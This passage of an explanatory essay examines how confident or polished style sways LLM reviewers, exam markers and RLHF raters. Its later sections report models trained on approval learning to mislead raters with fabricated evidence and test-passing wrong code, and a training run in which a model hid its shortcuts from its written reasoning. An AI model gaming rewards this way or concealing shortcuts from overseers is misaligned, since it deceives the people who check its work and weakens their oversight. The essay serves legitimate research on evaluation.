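| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

All six models preferred the confident versions. Gemini's preference was the weakest, and its scores also varied most when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant one. Its scores also agreed with human reviewers' scores more closely than the reviewers agreed with one another, so a model can match human scores well and still be swayed by style. The confident versions got higher marks even for soundness and evidence, although the experiments were the same.

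None of the differences between native and non-native versions was statistically significant. Four of the models rated the native versions as clearer, but their overall scores didn't reflect this. When told to give weight to style, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the native versions, so they could evidently tell the two apart. This is mildly good news for second-language writers, whom human reviewers may mark down for their English. But the non-native versions contained no mistakes, so the experiment can't show how the models would treat a paper with errors.

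Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but their follow-up tests point more towards a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6, so the hesitant versions were much further from normal writing. The researchers then changed hedges and boosters separately, with three of the models as reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores. Removing boosters affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and adding boosters to the hesitant versions lowered their scores.

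The scores for the unmodified papers also suggest that authors have little to gain from sounding more confident. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions slightly higher than the originals (by 0.07 and 0.12 points), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored them lower, and the other two models scored them about the same. All six scored the hesitant versions lower than the originals, so authors who hedge heavily have more reason to worry, at least with these models, several of which have newer successors.

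### Does a polished review show that someone read the paper?

A long, specific review used to be fairly good evidence that the reviewer had read the paper, because it was hard to write one without doing so. A language model can now produce one from the file in minutes, including a precise objection to a particular passage. Reviewers who haven't read the paper can therefore submit reviews as detailed as those from reviewers who have, which is another case of pooling.

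Many peer reviewers seem to have let AI write their reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes a detector of AI-written text, that machines wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026's official reviews in full. False alarms probably account for little of this. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram's detector on 5,000 human-written abstracts, it labelled only one as machine-written, though reviews may be harder to classify. The detector missed most rewrites by one recent model, so the true share could be higher.

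AI-assisted reviews can affect which papers a conference accepts. *The AI Review Lottery* (Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024. When an assisted and an unassisted review of the same paper gave different scores, the assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had received an assisted review.

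At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of recent reviews showed some machine writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits. Machine-written reviews were about as long as the others but much harder to read. They focused more on theory and less on data, so a journal that receives more of them may get less scrutiny of the evidence. Machine-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were probably ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgment or on the other reviewers.

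A detector can't show whether the reviewer read the paper. Some reviewers read carefully, make notes and have a model turn the notes into prose, which may help those who find it hard to write in English. Others upload the paper and paste in whatever the model returns. A detector could flag both kinds of review as fully machine-written. To tell them apart, an editor could ask the reviewer a follow-up question in conversation, where it is harder to pass off a model's reading of the paper as one's own.

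## Does a well-written essay still show that the student understands?

Teachers set some essays to test writing and others to test knowledge of a subject. In a composition exam, the examiner wants to measure the quality of the prose, so giving credit for style is part of marking. A biology essay is supposed to show what the student knows, and the prose is only the means of showing it. A marker who gives a biology essay extra credit for style is relying on a surface cue.

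Checking the content of a biology essay may not be enough. Checking the claims in a suspicious email shows whether to trust the email, but a teacher wants to know whether the student understands the topic, and a student can hand in an entirely correct essay without understanding any of it. Before language models, people who didn't understand a topic could rarely produce a good essay about it without copying or paying someone. A good essay was therefore a signal that was hard to fake, like a tailored proposal on Freelancer.com.

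### Spelling errors and marks for content

Markers were relying on surface cues long before ChatGPT. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, 51 trainee teachers rated four real essays by English learners after researchers had varied the number of spelling errors. The errors lowered the ratings of almost every quality of the text, not just the spelling, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect.

Spelling errors don't always lower grades. In an older experiment, 480 classroom teachers graded versions of one exam essay with 0, 6, 12 or 18 spelling errors, some typed and some in handwriting of varying neatness. Neither the errors nor the handwriting significantly affected the grades. The penalty probably depends on who is marking and what they think they are marking for. Spelling may matter more to people training to teach English.

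Software that scores content can ignore spelling fairly well. Horbach, Ding and Zesch found in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance* that some automatic scoring methods were little affected by misspellings at the rate students actually made them.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

The testing company ETS uses a program called E-rater to help score essays in exams such as the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. E-rater can't measure the quality of writing directly, so it measures features that tend to accompany good writing. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), it judged vocabulary by the length and rarity of words, and organisation and development by the number and length of an essay's parts. ETS weighted the features so that the total would match human graders' scores as closely as possible.

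Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the size of their libraries. The two usually go together, but anyone can buy books by the metre. To make the point, he and three students wrote a program called BABEL, which turns a few keywords into grammatical gibberish. One of its essays includes the words "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". E-rater gave that essay 6 out of 6 on a practice site for the GRE, and 16 of the 38 essays Perelman submitted got the same score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

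ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ran 106,239 BABEL essays through e-rater, and most scored 4 or 5. They then trained a classifier on the same measurements e-rater uses, and it separated BABEL essays from real ones without error in a test on about 41,000 essays. BABEL's vocabulary was so rare that its scores on one measure didn't overlap with real students' scores, yet the scoring formula had been giving credit for that rarity as a sign of sophistication.

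None of this shows that anyone got a good GRE score with gibberish. Students can't run BABEL in an exam hall, and Cahill and colleagues say that in important exams, human experts rescore an essay when e-rater's score is far from the human rater's. Perelman worries that students will instead memorise long words and pad their essays. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80–90% of scores unchanged, which suggests that using a few such words has little effect.

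The measures also affected some groups more than others. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China higher scores than human graders did, by about 0.6 standard deviations on one GRE essay, and gave African American test-takers lower scores. He suggests that e-rater missed many of the article errors common among Mandarin speakers but was good at catching non-standard verb forms. ETS's researchers explained the Chinese scores differently, saying that coaching schools had students memorise well-written passages that human graders recognised as off topic.

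### Machine-written answers in real exams

A language model can write essays that make sense, so human graders are no longer a reliable safeguard. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested this at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023, in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). They created 33 fake students and submitted 63 answers by GPT-4 to take-home exams in five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. They didn't edit the answers, except to remove reference lists and make minor formatting changes. The markers didn't know about the experiment, although the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true".

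Markers flagged only 4 of the 63 machine-written submissions (6%), and mentioned AI in just two of those cases. The machine-written answers scored about 5 percentage points higher than students' on average, or half the width of a British degree class. They scored lower than students' answers in the final-year module, but that result is based on three essays.

Scarfe and colleagues don't report how many real students the markers flagged, so we can't tell how strongly a flag indicated machine writing. The absence of a flag was clearly uninformative, because its likelihood ratio is at least 0.94 even if the markers flagged no real students. If machines wrote 10% of the answers in an exam, they would still have written at least about 9.5% of the unflagged ones. Nobody supervised the real students, and some of them probably used ChatGPT too, so the 5-point gap isn't purely a comparison between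 GPT-4 and unaided students.

Markers do little better when they know that some of the texts are machine-written. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, tested 89 trainee and 200 experienced teachers. Neither group could identify ChatGPT's texts among students' essays, and both were overconfident. Waltzer, Cox and Heyman gave 69 high-school teachers the easier task of picking out the ChatGPT essay from a pair that they knew contained one. The teachers were right 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Well-written student essays were especially hard to tell apart from ChatGPT's.

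Teachers also tend to take errors as a sign that a student wrote the text, according to TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*. A spelling mistake can therefore now count as evidence of honesty while still lowering the mark, and a student who writes unusually well may come under suspicion.

These experiments used models that are long out of date, and today's models are presumably harder to spot. The University of Warwick reports that students' writing became more formal and used a wider vocabulary after ChatGPT's release. Such changes normally take years of practice, so the researchers doubt that students' writing skills improved to match.

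### Does coursework still predict exam results?

If coursework no longer shows what students understand, it should predict their supervised exam results less well than it used to. The ideal test would follow one course from before 2023 until now, with the same essay assignments and supervised exam throughout. The available studies fall well short of this, and most are about mathematics or programming.

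The longest record is in *Argus* (2026), which describes software that scores homework in a programming course for signs of language-model use. In spring 2020, students with higher scores did slightly better in exams (a correlation of 0.16). In spring 2026, those with higher scores did considerably worse, with a correlation of about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final. No student in 2020 was using ChatGPT, so the software must have been picking up something else then, perhaps unusually tidy code. The early scores were nearly all low, however, which makes the 2020 figure unreliable. The later correlations can't show whether relying on AI left students less prepared or whether weaker students relied on it more. They also don't show how well homework marks predicted exam results.

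The most publicised case is a class at Brown University, where the average on Professor Roberto Serrano's take-home midterm was 96%, compared with 65–80% on his earlier midterms. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, the average then fell to 48% on the supervised final. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses the 59 students' scores and finds a correlation of only 0.06 between the two exams. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3.

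Cheating isn't the only possible explanation. The final may have been harder, and students do better with more time and less anxiety. The class had also tripled in size when Serrano announced the take-home format, so it may have attracted students who expected an easy course. Nearly everyone scored between 85% and 100% on the midterm, so it could hardly have ranked them well even if everyone had been honest. Whatever the cause, a high midterm score was almost no help in predicting who would do well in the final.

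*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared homework with supervised exams in 11 mathematics classes at a university in China. Homework averages were above 90% in every class, while final exam averages ranged from 49% to 79%. The correlation between homework and final exam scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as a collapse caused by AI, and call the negative one a "smoking gun".

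That goes too far. The class with the negative correlation probably had only 25 to 30 students, so its true correlation could easily be zero or slightly positive. The study also has no data from before ChatGPT, and homework may never have predicted these exams well. The supervised midterms are a better comparison. Across the 11 classes, the median correlation with the final was 0.58 for the midterm and 0.39 for homework, so homework was less informative than a supervised exam but still useful. Handwritten homework was no more informative than online homework, presumably because students can copy out a model's solution.

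*The impact of Generative AI on students' marks* (Dunn, 2025) reports marks from before and after ChatGPT in a first-year statistics course in Australia. By the latest semester, marks for a written project report no longer correlated with exam marks. But the exam was an unsupervised online quiz, and its average rose from 50% in 2022 to 71% in 2024, while report marks fell. The correlation may therefore have disappeared because the exam stopped measuring understanding. The report was also group work, so it is a poor guide to what any one student knows.

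Other courses show less damage. *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) found that unsupervised work still correlated with a supervised final, even among the students who used outside resources most. In the programming course described in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026), students could use AI freely on assignments but then took written quizzes on them in class. Their reported AI use did not correlate with their scores on the first quiz (a correlation of 0.01). Students may have misreported their use, but the quizzes also gave them a good reason to understand whatever they handed in.

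Together, these studies make it likely that unsupervised work has become less informative in some courses. They don't establish how much less, and they provide very little evidence about essays.

### Grades across whole universities

Larger studies use final grades, which combine coursework with exams. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. Few courses are at either extreme. Writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points.

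The rise occurred almost entirely in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. In courses with little homework, writing and coding tasks made no detectable difference to grades. If students had been learning more, their grades should have risen in those courses too, so Chirikov concludes that AI was doing the homework. This is good evidence that students in some courses now need less knowledge to earn the same grade, but he had no separate measure of what they knew.

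In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd found a similar pattern at an Israeli university. Weaker students' grades rose the most, which brought them closer to everyone else's, a partial form of pooling.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared courses at an American university by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work. The effect of ChatGPT on grades was small or indistinguishable from zero, depending on how they accounted for the pandemic. They could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a 4-point scale, which is less than half the step from B− to B. They also argue that the Israeli result becomes statistically insignificant in the strictest versions of the analysis.

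Zumel Dumlao and colleagues then tested more directly whether grades still reflect students' scores on the SAT or ACT, which many Americans take before college. Before the pandemic, a student who scored 100 points higher on the SAT than a classmate tended to get a grade 0.21 points higher. This link has weakened across the university, but no more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in others. The data rule out an extra decline in those courses of more than about a sixth.

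This is only partly reassuring. The SAT measures how well prepared students were when they arrived, not what they learned in a particular course. If well-prepared students also get better work out of a language model, grades could keep tracking SAT scores while becoming a worse guide to understanding. The syllabus archive also lacked computer science and business courses, where AI may matter more.

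The syllabuses show no sudden move to supervised exams after ChatGPT's release. Unsupervised work counted for about 60% of the grade in the typical student's courses just before the release, and for 50–63% afterwards. Teachers may still have limited the damage by making assignments harder or marking them more strictly, which a syllabus wouldn't show.

### When writing help makes marks fairer

Help with wording can also make an essay a better guide to what a student knows. If spelling errors lower the marks for content, correcting them removes an undeserved penalty. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT seemed to remove a similar penalty for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

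A simple model shows how much depends on the kind of help. Suppose that a mark depends on knowledge $K$, language skill $L$ and the marker's inconsistency $E$, which are unrelated to one another and vary equally between essays:

$$\text{mark} = K + \tfrac{1}{2}L + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$

The correlation between marks and knowledge is then $1/\sqrt{1.5}$, or 0.82. If every student uses a tool that only corrects the language, $L$ no longer varies and the correlation rises to 0.89. If the tool also supplies most of the content, so that only a fifth of the differences in knowledge show in the essay, the correlation falls to $0.2/\sqrt{0.29}$, or 0.37. The weights are invented, but the direction of each change doesn't depend on them. A marker who sees only the finished essay usually can't tell which kind of help the student had.

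The kind of help also seems to matter for learning. In the experiments that Zumel Dumlao and colleagues review, AI tutors designed to guide students through problems improved the students' later work without AI. Unrestricted access to AI during graded work tended to raise performance at the time but lower it afterwards, sometimes below that of students who had never had access. Some students also seem to be doing less of the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve fell by 11.6% relative to problems that were harder for AI, but only when the students were unsupervised.

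Access to AI doesn't always harm learning, though. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a course in which the instructor, who writes as rojasc, allowed AI in some sections and not in others. Exam results were similar in both groups, although 57 students are too few to reveal a modest difference. Marks on the take-home essays were high in both groups, so the essays did little to show which students would do well in the exam.

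## Do people who rate model answers mistake good style for correctness?

Raters score or compare a language model's answers, and developers use their judgments to train the model. If raters take confident wording as a sign of correctness, the model may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. Their mistake can therefore have a much wider effect than that of a marker who gives one student's essay too much credit for style.

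### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Asking people about every answer the model writes during training would cost too much, so developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score $r$. They adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using the formula

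$$P(\text{rater prefers answer 1}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \quad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores predict an even chance that a rater will prefer either answer, and a lead of 0.41 predicts a 60% chance that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

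A reward model's preference for style comes from the raters' choices. If raters who see two versions of the same answer choose the more confident one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score confident wording 0.41 higher.

Training can turn this mild preference into a fixed habit. Developers normally limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result for the best possible model under such a limit. That model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller $\tau$ allows more drift. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the confident version by about 58, so a model that sounded confident half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterward.

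Training amplifies a preference for correct answers in the same way, but only if raters can recognise them and the model can produce them. A model can word almost any answer confidently, but it can't easily learn new facts from people's ratings of its answers.

### What raters overlooked in 2023

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 answers, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, presumably because finding them takes more work.

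The team then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive answers. They also thought the uncertain answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the team found fewer. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The team's checks are not a neutral standard, however, because the team knew what they were testing.

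Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). This correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the ratings or better answers just sounded more assertive. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. We would expect this if training amplifies raters' preferences, but it is only one model.

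Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, directly compared errors of fact with errors of language. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected them by hand where necessary. Crowdworkers, 20 "experts" and two language models then compared the versions in pairs. The table shows four of the versions. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

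| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowdworkers rated the factually wrong answers above the ungrammatical ones, but their 10-point lead means they would win only 51% of the time. Length mattered more, since the wrong answers would beat the short correct ones about 58% of the time. The factual errors were not subtle; one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The crowd's ratings were all fairly close, which suggests that many crowdworkers were not reading carefully, rather than that they strongly preferred good grammar.

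The experts preferred the ungrammatical answers to the factually wrong ones, by a margin that implies a win rate of about 78%. They were people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, not specialists in the questions' subjects, and each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1, both now obsolete, rated the factually wrong answers higher.

### Training on approval

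Neither experiment trained a model on the ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models. One wrote programs, and the other answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice.

The team trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the raters, who mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

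Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew the programming language then judged the models' work, without knowing whether it was produced before or after training. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program.

| | Reading, trained on judgments of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
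| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In programming, the raters' approval and error rates both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading test, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

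Style in the narrow sense explains only part of this. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. But in the programming task, the wrong programs became harder to read. Raters could no longer follow the logic, so they relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. In both tasks, training favoured whatever got past a hurried rater.

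The time limits matter a great deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which few people can read in three minutes, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so the problem lies mainly in what the reward measures.

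The models in all these experiments are long out of date, and more recent tests with people are much smaller. In one, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters compared 96 pairs of answers with the source material in view. They called 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, plausible range 59% to 82%). So people's preferences can follow correctness reasonably well when they can check answers against the source material. But a language model assigned the correctness scores, and the raters were not specialists judging difficult work. Repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment with current models and subject specialists would be far more informative.

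### Taking style out of a public ranking

Chatbot Arena turns its users' choices into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use, except that each model has a single strength, $\beta$, instead of a score for each answer. In 2024 the site introduced "style control", which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds a term for the style of the two answers:

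$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ records an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ is the weight that users give to each. In practice, Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total for the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

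Suppose model A writes 600 tokens per answer, model B writes 300, and A wins 55% of their comparisons. The scaled difference in length is 300/900, or 0.33. If $\gamma$ for length is 1 (an invented value) and the formatting is the same, length adds 0.33 to A's side of the formula. A 55% win rate corresponds to a total of only 0.20, so $\beta_A - \beta_B$ must be −0.13. If their answers were equally long, B would win about 53% of the time, so B moves above A in the ranking.

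Rankings on the site did change this way. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. Length had by far the largest effect of the features measured.

The correction can err in both directions. It leaves in the effect of any feature that $s$ doesn't record, such as a confident tone. Arena, as the site is now called, later added a control for sentiment, but other features remain uncontrolled. The correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues note that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. If users prefer it for the explanation, the formula still attributes some of that preference to length. To separate the effects of length and quality, someone would have to vary length at random while keeping quality the same.

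Even a perfect correction for style would not make the ranking measure correctness. If two answers have the same length and formatting but only one is true, the ranking still depends on whether users notice the error.

### Correcting reward models and LLM reviewers

Reward models can learn similar preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines several, including preferences for long answers, many paragraphs and exclamation marks. Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, with mixed results.

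In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a much longer version of the correct answer. An older reward model was no better than chance at choosing the correct answer over the wrong one when they were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, so they sometimes gave a higher score to a concise wrong answer.

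All five also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both versions of an answer were wrong, they usually scored the one without the hedge higher, even though it is more likely to mislead someone.

Fein and colleagues then tried a simple correction. They compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same answers, took the average difference and subtracted that component before the model calculated its score. They did the same for hedging and for the order of the answers. The correction reduced all three biases without noticeably lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. This kind of correction was much less suited to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or to the reward models' preferences for the style of particular language models.

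A reward model that passes such a test can still produce a worse language model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers argue that features such as length and confidence tend to go together in the answers people like, so when one stops earning reward, training pushes the model towards the other.

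Developers can easily miss this because they usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, while the trained model writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can reliably distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to tell the difference. They demonstrated the shift in only one small language model, so we don't know from their work how often it happens in commercial training.

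LLM reviewers that compare chatbot answers also have strong preferences about formatting. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five language models chose between formatted and plain answers in 30 pairs. The people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it almost every time. One of the people was the study's first author, and with so few verdicts, the true figure for these readers could easily be 50% or 65%. But any plausible figure is far below the rate for those four models, so most of the models' preference probably isn't a response to what readers find useful.

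Such preferences can make an LLM reviewer unreliable for measuring progress. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that LLM reviewers' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

### When training acts on written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model is about to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault, this reasoning often reveals it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the model's reward depended on its written reasoning as well as its solutions.

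During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure overstates the decline in open shortcut-taking because it is based on word counts. As a rough calculation, suppose the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, so the number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A person reading the reasoning would find slightly fewer shortcuts and might conclude that the model had improved.

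In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. This doesn't show that the pressure caused the additional shortcuts, which might have appeared anyway. The run was also small and did not contribute to any released model.

Training that discourages a sign of deceit or poor work can make the sign rarer without reducing the deceit or poor work itself. This can happen when raters mark down every admission of doubt, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the admission, which is much easier than becoming more accurate.

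### Clarity that helps and polish that misleads

Raters have some good reasons to reward style. A correct answer is of little use to someone who can't follow it, and a recipe works better as a numbered list than as one long paragraph. People can also value clear writing without trusting it more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had polished, especially for clarity and excitement. They were divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others the polished versions.

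Asking raters to score accuracy and style separately doesn't help much if they can't or won't check the facts. When Wu and Aji tried it, separate scoring improved GPT-4's judgments of accuracy but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone made factual errors harder for crowdworkers to notice even when they were asked specifically about those errors, which suggests why separate scores didn't help them.

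A better way to distinguish helpful clarity from misleading polish is to rewrite both right and wrong answers without changing their claims, and see which ones readers then accept. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Clearer wording | 75% | 15% | 5 |
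| More polished wording | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

Clearer wording helps readers accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while polished wording makes them accept more of both. If half the answers are right, readers accept 45% of the original answers, 45% of the clearer ones and 75% of the polished ones. A developer who measured only the approval rate would see no benefit from clarity and would train the model to write polished answers.

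Before training, the model in Wen and colleagues' study divided its code into separate functions. This clarity helped raters find mistakes and reject wrong programs, but the training rewarded only their approval, and the code became less clear.

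## What does hedging say about whether a claim is true?

Raters, reward models and LLM reviewers all tend to mark down hedged text. This would make sense if hedges were a reliable sign of mistakes, but in the lie-detection studies, sounding uncertain was only a weak sign of lying. In writing, how useful a hedge is as evidence depends on why the writer used it.

### Why people write "may"

In the report of a small trial, the "may" in "This supplement may lower blood pressure" can express real uncertainty. If blood pressure fell slightly more among people who took the supplement, but chance could explain the difference, the trial hasn't settled whether the supplement works.

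A hedged sentence in a review article can reflect politeness or custom. Hyland's *Writing without conviction?* (1996), which analyses 26 molecular biology articles, argues that hedges let scientists state claims precisely and cautiously while showing deference to colleagues who might disagree. An author might write "may" about an effect she considers well established because a blunter sentence would sound presumptuous. The usual amount of hedging also differs between fields and languages, so the claims in a heavily hedged paper aren't necessarily less certain than those in a lightly hedged one.

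The word "may" on a supplement's label can be an evasion. The seller wants buyers to believe the claim but doesn't want to defend it if it turns out to be false.

A hedge tells readers about the evidence if the writer would have dropped it had the evidence been stronger. The researchers who ran the trial would have written "lowers". The polite reviewer and the evasive seller would probably have kept the "may", so their hedges reveal little about the evidence. Language models learned to write from all these kinds of text, so a hedge in a chatbot's answer could be little more than a habit of style.

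### Calibrated but useless

Calibration is the match between how confident someone sounds and how often they are right. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, and a model uses it in 100 answers. The model is calibrated if about 70 of those answers are right, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 90 are.

Good calibration doesn't make a hedge informative. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could predict a 30% chance of rain every morning. She would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

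The table shows two invented models that each give 200 answers and get 140 of them right.

| | Answers with "probably" | Share right | Answers without it | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 70% | 0 | – |
| Model B | 100 | 50% | 100 | 90% |

A hedge is a warning only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it writes "probably" at the same rate on both (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even experienced readers can't use the word to find its mistakes. Model B is overconfident when it writes "probably", but readers can learn to discount the word, and its hedges are far more useful for finding errors. It hedges 50 of its 60 wrong answers (83%) and 50 of its 140 right ones (36%), so a hedge has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 as a sign of error.

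### How well models' hedges track their mistakes

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how models hedge without being asked to in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open-weight models (models anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered nearly all the rest.

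| | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete questions | 22.3% | 8.2% | 2.7 |
| Incomplete questions | 27.3% | 16.4% | 1.7 |
| All questions | 24.7% | 11.1% | 2.2 |

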